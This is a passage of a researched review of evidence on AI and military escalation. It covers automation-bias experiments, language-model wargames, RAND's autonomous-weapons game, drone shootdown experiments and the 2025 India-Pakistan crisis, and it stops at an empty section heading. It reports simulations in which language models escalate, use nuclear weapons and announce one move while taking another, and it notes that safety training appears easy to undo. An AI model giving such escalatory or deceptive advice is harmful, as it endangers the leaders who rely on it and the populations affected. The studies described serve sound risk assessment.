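RAND's argument assumes automation bias, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) later tested for directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Their experiment involved 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024.

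Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with seven or ten seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its training, and whether it was right.

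People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after hearing from the AI, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this evidence, leaders with a moderate background in AI would be the most likely to rely on an AI adviser.

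These figures measure reliance more than automation bias, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants also averaged only 53 per cent in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 50, and people that unsure have good reason to take advice.

The participants in the earlier survey were members of the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from that survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer.

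| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjusting for skill, age, sex and views of AI | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets also took the adviser's readiness into account. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in training. Young people in the public sample barely distinguished between the two.

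Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what one would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. In that case, cadets who gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would have been counted as rejecting good advice.

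The result on automation bias is more convincing and mildly reassuring about officers. It does not prove that military training made the difference, since the cadets volunteered in return for a small course credit and took the test three years after the public did. Aircraft recognition is also a favourable test because each picture has a right answer, while a president who is told that a limited strike will make the enemy back down has no similar way to check that prediction.

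RAND's fear that people will trust AI too much after it succeeds also has some support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. People could therefore check an AI adviser less if it had been right for years.

### Five language models in a simulated world

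Language models made it possible to test whether an AI's advice would be any good, because a researcher can describe a crisis to a model in ordinary words and ask what to do.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight fictional countries loosely based on real ones. In each run, one model made the decisions for all eight. Every simulated day for two weeks, each country could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. Some runs began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no crisis. The researchers did not tell the models that this was a simulation.

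The researchers scored each action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for routine actions, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. The table shows the results of the ten runs for each model that began without a crisis.

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
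| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. They also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues could not find a pattern that predicted these jumps.

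The scores are harder to interpret than the nuclear figures. One act of posturing outweighs a peace offer, so a country that mixed the two equally would appear to escalate. The score also rises with the number of actions. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, partly because it took about three times as many actions. For GPT-3.5, a nuclear action rate of 0.2 per cent meant an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per two-week run that began in peace.

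GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people rate highly. Companies do not normally sell such raw models. GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons far more often than any other model, and once gave this reason: "We have it! Let's use it." The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that later training greatly restrains a model, but Rivera and colleagues warn that this training seems fairly easy to undo.

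### How much the instructions matter

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought that simple precautions could remove much of the danger. They reran the version of Rivera's game that starts without a crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model whose developers had done less to make it safe. They changed either the model's instructions or its temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

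| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

When told to consider de-escalation, the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because anyone can make these changes without technical training.

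Their results could equally worry a government. If fewer than 50 extra words in a prompt of about 1,800 can more than halve the escalation score, an officer who words a question aggressively may get aggressive advice without realizing why. The test covered only one small model, and the countries still escalated over the two weeks, though less.

Elbaum and Panter also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. The models differed widely and were most aggressive when told to act for the United States or Britain. A model that seems cautious in a neutral test could therefore give different advice to an American president.

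### Language models against human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, by giving both the same crisis. In the scenario, set in 2026, Chinese militia boats approach an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the US president and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second half, the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players have to choose a response.

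The models simulated whole teams of advisers, including their discussions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, GPT-4 on 10 and the newer GPT-4o on 9.

The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three. In one test, the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation with China, to its briefing, and GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats. The briefing put the protection of American lives and ships first, and the model may have given that too much weight.

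The models were particularly bad at representing disagreement. Their simulated advisers kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing them as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A leader who consulted such a model to hear several points of view might get the same view repeated.

### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

The models in the 2024 studies are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

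In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose its real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move knew the change was unintended.

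At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
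|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Even when they were losing, the models never used any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option that the accident rule turned into all-out war. Those two outcomes reflect the accident rule more than GPT-5.2's choices, although it had already escalated far enough for an accident to be catastrophic.

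GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost every match against the other models. With a deadline, it won three-quarters of its matches, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear signalling to threatening strategic strikes. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the 19th. Gemini had just predicted that it would stick to conventional forces, because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that testers should vary the time pressure. His deadlines came with different stories, however, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

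The rules also encouraged escalation. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides were destroyed only if they chose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win before the other retaliated. The game therefore left out second-strike forces, which are the main reason real leaders have not launched such attacks. A model that never conceded may have been playing well under these rules.

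Payne also gave each leader a personality. He described one as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and warned the other about this. He argues that the profiles cannot explain everything, because the models behaved quite differently from one another with the same profiles. That is a good argument about the differences between the models, but it does not explain why all three used nuclear weapons so readily.

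### Where the escalation comes from

The political scientists Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie object that games between models show much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson report this argument and agree with it. Human leaders feel fear, and they know their own families and cities are at risk. Payne himself suggests that such feelings may partly explain why people have refrained from using nuclear weapons for so long.

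This is a strong objection to using the games to predict how two governments would behave. It matters less when the games are used to study what an AI adviser would recommend, because a government then needs to know the model's own tendencies. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think wargames should study machines for this reason.

League and Dawson ran a small wargame in which models led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a border crisis. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The two countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

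The escalation in these studies has at least three proposed explanations. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Panda and Reddie attribute it to the training text, which contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how crises end peacefully. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar. League and Dawson suspect the goals set in the game, but they say they cannot tell which explanation is right because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways.

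The other experiments suggest that no single explanation will be enough. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base behaved very differently, which suggests that the training developers add later affects behaviour. Mistral-7B's behaviour changed with its instructions, and GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing only the goals and the way the model makes its moves. This would cost less than a human wargame and would show whether the earlier results came from the models or from the rules of the games.

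If League and Dawson's models used nuclear weapons because they had goals, that would not make an AI adviser safe. Governments in a crisis also have goals, and staff would normally tell the adviser what they were, so a leader would be asking for help under conditions close to those in which the models used nuclear weapons.

Running the same model more times will not reveal its bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher with a thumb on the scale, who can weigh a steak a hundred times and get a precise but wrong answer. Models can also repeat history instead of reasoning about it. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A nuclear crisis would be new, so a model that fell back on the nearest historical example could give confident advice that did not fit the situation.

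None of these experiments tested both halves of RAND's argument together. The tests of trust used pictures of aircraft, and in the wargames no human leader decided whether to follow a model's advice.

### Language models reached military staffs early

Geist and Lohn looked ahead to 2040, but armed forces began trying out general-purpose language models within about five years of their study. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from July 2023 that the US Department of Defense was testing five of them as planners in a simulated conflict. Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force colonel involved in the tests, said the military could deploy a language model "in the very near term". By July 2025, according to Elbaum and Panter, American national security agencies had begun using business versions of models familiar to the public. Developers were also working on tools to help senior officials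 plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. Elbaum and Panter imagine an officer at US European Command giving a model the latest data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter an attack.

The RAND paper also had the order of events wrong. Geist and Lohn expected AI to earn trust by winning wargames and then become an adviser. Language models spread because they were useful for summarizing and drafting documents, before anyone had shown that they gave sound advice in a crisis. Geist and Lohn wanted any AI with a part in nuclear decisions to undergo rigorous testing, including simulated attacks. A government can require such testing much more easily for a system built for the purpose than for a chatbot that a junior officer uses to draft one paragraph of a briefing.

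More specialized decision-support systems have also spread, mainly for choosing targets. Using the Maven Smart System, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues report that American forces used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, where senior commanders received information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days.

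## Fighting at machine speed and misread signals

Targeting systems such as Maven help people choose targets faster, but a person still formally decides. The studies of 2017 to 2021 also considered future forces whose machines would make many battlefield decisions themselves. They described two ways such forces could escalate a conflict, and often treated the two as one. Machines might act faster than leaders could intervene. Software might also miss people's signals of restraint, or send signals that nobody intended.

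Speed and misread signals need different remedies. A government worried about speed can make its machines wait for permission at certain points, though this gives up some military advantage. Waiting would not prevent misread signals, because software that treats every pause in enemy fire as a chance to attack will do so whether it acts within a second or an hour. Likewise, software that interpreted every signal correctly could still start a battle before the president heard about the first shot.

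### Which systems are too fast for people

Many autonomous systems are not especially fast. According to Junichi Fukuda's December 2020 review for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* distinguishes pure software from systems that move physically, and systems that work at machine speed from those slow enough for people to take part.

| | Machine speed | Slow enough for people |
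|---|---|---|
| Software | Defences against cyberattack and jamming | Decision-support systems |
| Physical systems | Missile defence, systems that shoot down rockets fired at a tank | Loitering weapons (drones that search for a target and then dive into it), smart decoys, some drone swarms, supply vehicles |

Fukuda expects the slower physical systems to become the most common. He thinks faster systems are generally riskier, with exceptions. A missile defence system, for example, reacts in seconds, but it mostly destroys incoming weapons, and an operator can supervise it. He is more worried about cyber defence, where waiting for a person could mean losing. Even with time to decide, an operator who cannot follow a machine's reasoning may simply do what it recommends.

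AI speeds up decisions more than movement. A swarm of drones might pick its targets in milliseconds, but at 180 km/h the drones still need 20 minutes to fly 60 km. A runaway exchange is therefore easiest to imagine in cyberspace, or between forces already within range of each other.

### RAND's wargame

RAND used a wargame to explore both problems. Its lead designer, Yuna Wong, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions that fast. The game was set in a future Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

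Fukuda recounts the main moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier was not very modern, so the attack had little effect.
2. The United States and Japan held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
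3. China began a limited blockade of Japan. On its AI's instructions, it sent one destroyer to block one port. The Americans were baffled and saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China took a harder line and began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and drones launched from ships to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board. These were the first deaths.
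6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. This is roughly what happened in the game until the submarine sank. The first deaths "really raised the temperature", according to Wong, and play changed afterwards.

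Players also used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment, according to RAND's summary of the report. The logic is similar to automating a nuclear threat, since a ship that will fire without waiting for its captain is harder to intimidate. But a rival cannot see the setting, because a ship on full autonomy looks the same from outside as one whose captain approves every shot.

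### Whether speed caused the escalation

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong likewise says the machines escalated in ways humans did not expect and could not manage. But the moves Fukuda describes are better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed.

China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft are a clear case of inadvertent escalation. They killed nobody, so China may have considered them low-risk, but the allies saw them as intolerable. The allies then deliberately sank the submarine. A slower Chinese AI could have caused the same misunderstanding.

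In the one-ship blockade, an AI recommended a move that made sense by its own calculations, but the human opponents could not tell what it meant. Most warnings about signals concern the reverse problem, in which machines misread people. RAND concluded more broadly that deterrence would now depend on more than humans understanding each other. Each side would also have to anticipate its own machines and its opponent's, and the machines would have to interpret people and one another.

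A game with human players is also a poor way to study speed. People need minutes or hours to discuss a move, so the designers have to decide what fast machines would have done in the meantime. The result may depend heavily on those assumptions.

The report also compared combinations of people and machines. Fukuda describes two of these, and the political scientist James Johnson describes a third in his article *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

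| Who mostly decides | Who is mostly in the field | Risk of escalation | Cost of a miscalculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Machines | Lower | Lower |
| Machines | People | Very high | Higher |
| Machines | Machines | Higher | Lower |

The reasoning is that people understand signals better than machines do and take longer to decide, which leaves more time to de-escalate. Losing machines also creates less pressure for revenge than losing people. In the game, the United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into the field. China relied on AI for many decisions but still had crews at risk, partly because it had modernized slowly.

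Fukuda notes that the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. A government that saw this disadvantage might decide to hand more decisions to machines.

The game cannot show that the mixture of people and machines caused China's aggressive behavior. China was also the side trying to change the status quo, and an ambitious power might have behaved aggressively with any equipment. A blockade of Japan would be dangerous even without AI. RAND did not run a comparison game in which China had the same ambitions but ordinary forces.

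One exploratory game can reveal possibilities its designers had missed and show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how likely the sequence is or how much AI contributed to it. RAND recommended more games with other scenarios.

### Laird's four routes to escalation

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND report, applied the report's concerns to a confrontation between the United States and Russia. He expected Russia to fall behind in autonomous weapons because it was short of money and rarely matched American weapons with similar ones. It would instead rely on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. In a crisis, an American force fighting at machine speed could then face an opponent whose strongest response was nuclear.

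Laird described four ways in which autonomous weapons could make such a crisis less stable:

- Fear of sudden defeat: a state that expects a fast and powerful attack may strike first. In a war, fear of losing at machine speed could push it to escalate, possibly to nuclear use.
- Loss of political control: fighting moves faster than leaders can exchange messages, consider diplomacy or find a way out.
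- Threats to nuclear forces: an attack on conventional targets looks like the start of an attempt to disarm the other side.
- Misread signals: weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity treat a lull as a chance to attack, or treat a show of resolve as preparation for an assault.

In Laird's account, signals could be misread even if autonomous weapons left enough time for diplomacy. He therefore treats speed and misread signals as separate dangers, while RAND's summary of the game tends to merge them.

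Laird's example of a threat to nuclear forces is set in about 2030. Russia has invaded the Baltic states, and NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. NATO sees this as an ordinary part of driving out the invaders. Russia may see it as the first step towards disabling the air-defence and command networks that its nuclear forces also use, and feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while it still can. Barry Posen described this danger in the 1980s, and crewed bombers or cruise missiles could create the same impression. Laird argues only that autonomous weapons would strengthen a fear Russia already has about American precision weapons.

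The argument about political control is stronger. Laird cites the political scientist Alexander George, who saw a basic tension between the military's wish to fight effectively and a leader's need to keep control of events. Acting before an enemy can react is an obvious advantage against a weak state, but against a nuclear-armed state it may leave the enemy's leaders no time to choose restraint.

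Whether weapons would misread a lull depends on how engineers program them. A navy could set its drones to stop firing when the enemy does. But an enemy that knew the rule could pause to reload or move its forces, so commanders would be tempted to remove it. A human commander faces the same dilemma but can consider a speech, a phone call or the state of negotiations.

In a related argument about thresholds, Johnson (2021) writes in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that rivals need continuous feedback on how far the other side thinks the conflict has gone, and that faster decisions leave less time to get it. Like Laird's, his argument is theoretical. In his earlier article, Johnson acknowledged that the discussion was largely speculative because nobody had yet seen how AI would affect escalation in the real world.

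### Why a crew may deter better than a drone

RAND also reported that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. A familiar explanation is what strategists call a tripwire. A small force may be unable to stop an invasion, but killing its members would make it hard for their government to stay out of the war, while destroying a few drones would not.

However, RAND's players did not necessarily see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment. This matters for allies such as Japan, which have to judge whether the United States would defend them. The two findings are compatible if an ally cares mainly about the force's capability, while an enemy also considers what would happen after destroying it. A single game is not enough to establish either finding.

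Drones are a weak tripwire, but that could be an advantage once shooting starts, because leaders have more room to hold back if nobody dies. Two incidents in 2015 fit this idea. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. In November, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

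In *Wargame of Drones*, which discusses these incidents, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested the idea by changing only one detail of a crisis. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each representing American military planners. Half of the participants had worked in air defence or drone operations.

In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

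| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to the wreckage | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Relied on non-violent responses such as diplomacy or a show of force | 4 | 0 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there would be only a one in 35 chance that those three were exactly the teams that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg does not treat the games as a statistical test, and he puts more weight on what the players said.

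Teams that lost a drone joked about it. One participant summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still wanted to discourage further attacks and proposed measures such as fighter escorts, diplomatic protests and threats of future retaliation. When a crew had died, an Army colonel said "the gloves are off", but all three teams still tried to limit the damage. One rejected a plan to destroy a company of missile sites and chose instead to hit a single launcher from friendly airspace.

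Anger explains only part of this difference. Most of the discussion was about the future, including how to protect other crews and whether the United States would look weak. This suggests that restraint after losing a drone is partly calculated and could change if the drone were more valuable or its loss exposed something important.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, giving them a similar scenario and five responses to choose from, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived and was captured or rescued.

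These experiments provide much better evidence than the RAND game on how people respond to an uncrewed loss, because each includes a comparison. They provide less evidence about what happens afterwards. The teams faced one incident and no live opponent, all the participants were American, and people controlled the drone remotely. In RAND's game, China repeatedly attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft while trying to cut Japan off from the sea. Lin-Greenberg expects states to lose patience after repeated attacks, especially if the losses start to weaken their forces.

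### More clashes, but milder ones

Restraint after the loss of a drone could also encourage attacks on drones. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected no retaliation. Governments are also more willing to send drones into danger than crewed aircraft. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but each confrontation less likely to escalate.

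Whether drones make rivals safer overall depends on how much they lower the chance that an incident escalates and how much they increase the number of incidents. Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to a wider conflict. They can expect a wider conflict once every five years on average. If drones halve the chance per incident but triple the number of incidents, they can expect one every three years and four months. If incidents increase by only half, the rivals are safer with drones. The experiments show that the chance per incident falls, but they do not measure these rates.

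A second RAND study shows how readily commanders might risk machines. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial board game to pit American ground troops against Russian ones. Players used robotic combat vehicles for armed scouting and often as bait. Using them as bait makes sense in a war because the enemy reveals its position when it fires at them, but in a crisis where neither side has fired yet, it encourages the other side to fire first.

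Remotely operated vehicles also did worse in these games than fully autonomous ones because the enemy could exploit their weaknesses. An army may therefore find it hardest to keep a person at the controls when it faces a capable opponent, which can jam its radio links.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a rare case of nuclear-armed rivals using uncrewed weapons against each other. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count it as the two countries' sixth militarized crisis since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. *Four Days in May* (2025), Christopher Clary's reconstruction of the events for the Stimson Center, calls it the first drone warfare between them. Many details of the fighting remain disputed.

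| Date | Main events |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blames Pakistan, which denies involvement. |
| 7 May | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan appears to shoot down several Indian aircraft. |
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan appears to send drones and missiles against sites in India. India names 15. |
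| Morning of 8 May | India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars with drones. |
| Night of 8–9 May | Both sides launch more drone attacks. |
| Night of 9–10 May | India widens its strikes, and Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles. |
| 10 May | The two sides agree to a ceasefire after American diplomacy. |

The conflict spread quickly but did not escalate at machine speed. According to NBR's *The May 2025 India–Pakistan Conflict*, Pakistan aimed its second wave of drones and missiles at 36 locations, up from 15 in the first. India waited 15 days before its first strikes, and later rounds were hours apart, so leaders had time to choose their next move. India's drones included the Harpy, which can find and attack a radar without an operator choosing the target, but people still decided when to launch it and where to send it.

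Misread signals played a larger part. Pakistan publicly denied sending drones on the night of 7 May, so the Pakistani public saw India's retaliation the next morning as a new act of aggression. Pakistan's chief military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". India announced that it had responded in the same domain and with the same intensity. But Pakistan's first drones had flown towards comparatively small cities, while India's reply reached Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities. Even Pakistanis who believed India's version might have seen that as escalation. All of these signals came from governments, and better software would not have made them clearer.

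Uncrewed weapons helped both sides limit the fighting in one respect. Clary found no evidence that either side's crewed aircraft entered the other's airspace, so neither government had to deal with a captured pilot. Drones also gave each side an option between accepting a setback and launching a major attack. That option may have restrained them, or it may have prolonged a conflict that could have ended on the first day.

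India's choice of targets is also consistent with Lin-Greenberg's findings. All three of his teams that lost a crew wanted to attack enemy forces, and two chose to weaken the enemy's air defences. India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars the day after it apparently lost several crewed jets. But the Indian government described these attacks as a response to Pakistan's drones, and Clary points out that weakening air defences would make any later Indian strikes easier. We therefore can't tell from the crisis whether the lost jets mattered. We also learn little from it about restraint after losing drones, because most of the drones were shot down while attacking, and those attacks gave the other side a separate reason to respond.

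Experts disagree about how well the two governments controlled events. Clary thinks both tried to calibrate their attacks and had some success, although each sometimes surprised the other. Joshua White, a former American official, is more sceptical. In Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war*, he describes much of the fighting as improvised and the battlefield as "frighteningly opaque" at times. Outsiders helped to end the fighting. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) lists reliance on third parties and face-saving stories among the means of de-escalation. On 9 May, after receiving what CNN called alarming intelligence, Vice President JD Vance phoned Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. Such diplomacy takes hours, which a faster conflict might not allow.

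### No known clash at machine speed

No documented clash between states appears to have escalated because machines acted too fast for people to intervene. Automated air defences have hit friendly and civilian aircraft, but those were errors by individual systems, not exchanges between two countries' machines.

This is only weak evidence against the warnings. Few conflicts have involved two states with large numbers of fast autonomous weapons, and armed forces seldom publish records that would show whether a person had time to stop an attack. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that how fast militaries can absorb AI matters more for reducing nuclear risk than how fast AI itself advances. If so, the conditions for a machine-speed clash may take years to develop even though the software already exists.

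Laird and RAND assume that people will use extra time to hold back, but experiments have not tested this. The CSIS simulations of 2023 varied what players knew about a rival's AI, and Lin-Greenberg varied whether an aircraft had a crew. A similar experiment could test the assumption by giving every team the same crisis but letting only half of them pause their machines before the next exchange.

Tom Shugart of CNAS, a retired submarine commander, ran a game with the Hoover Institution in which large American and Chinese fleets of uncrewed vessels and aircraft met during a crisis in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that existing rules for avoiding collisions are poorly suited to such fleets. Some require a lookout on duty at all times, which an uncrewed vessel cannot provide, and others apply only to crewed ships and aircraft.

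The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refuses to. Shugart argues that this would have little downside, since the United States would probably program its vessels to behave that way regardless. Publishing the rules would make it easier for a Chinese commander to tell a routine manoeuvre from a threat, though the rules would not slow a battle that had already begun.

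## Accidents and unpredictable behaviour in autonomous weapons

UNIDIR's researchers studied the danger that an autonomous weapon might do something nobody wanted. In *Unintentional risks*, a presentation to diplomats in Geneva, Borrie (2016) defined these risks as those that arise if autonomous weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intended. Accidental escalation through an autonomous weapon would begin with such a failure, although a weapon that works as intended can also alarm an opponent.

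### Why complex systems have accidents

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) distinguishes failures from accidents. A weapon fails when it stops performing as its designers meant it to, even if it keeps operating. A failure becomes an accident when it harms people nobody meant to harm, or harms people at the wrong time or place.

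The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so a problem in one immediately affects the next. At Three Mile Island, the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

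UNIDIR expected at least some autonomous weapons to have both properties, and warned that safeguards could make matters worse. A backup adds parts that can interact, makes the system harder to understand and may encourage its operators to take risks.

Other researchers are more optimistic. According to high reliability theory, an organization can run hazardous technology very safely if it trains constantly and never stops worrying about failure. Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers have fewer accidents than expected for such dangerous work. UNIDIR replied that safety is only one of a military's aims. A commander who wants surprise may order radio silence, even though the operators then cannot tell whether a weapon has gone wrong. Commanders may also not want their weapons to be too predictable, because the enemy could learn to counter them.

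Perrow's theory holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, but it gives no accident rate, so they could happen once a month or once a century. Commercial aviation is such a system, and it has become extremely safe because airlines learned from millions of ordinary flights a year and from public investigations of crashes. Armed forces have a harder time learning this way because they rarely fight major wars, their enemies change their methods, and they keep many of their failures secret.

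### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

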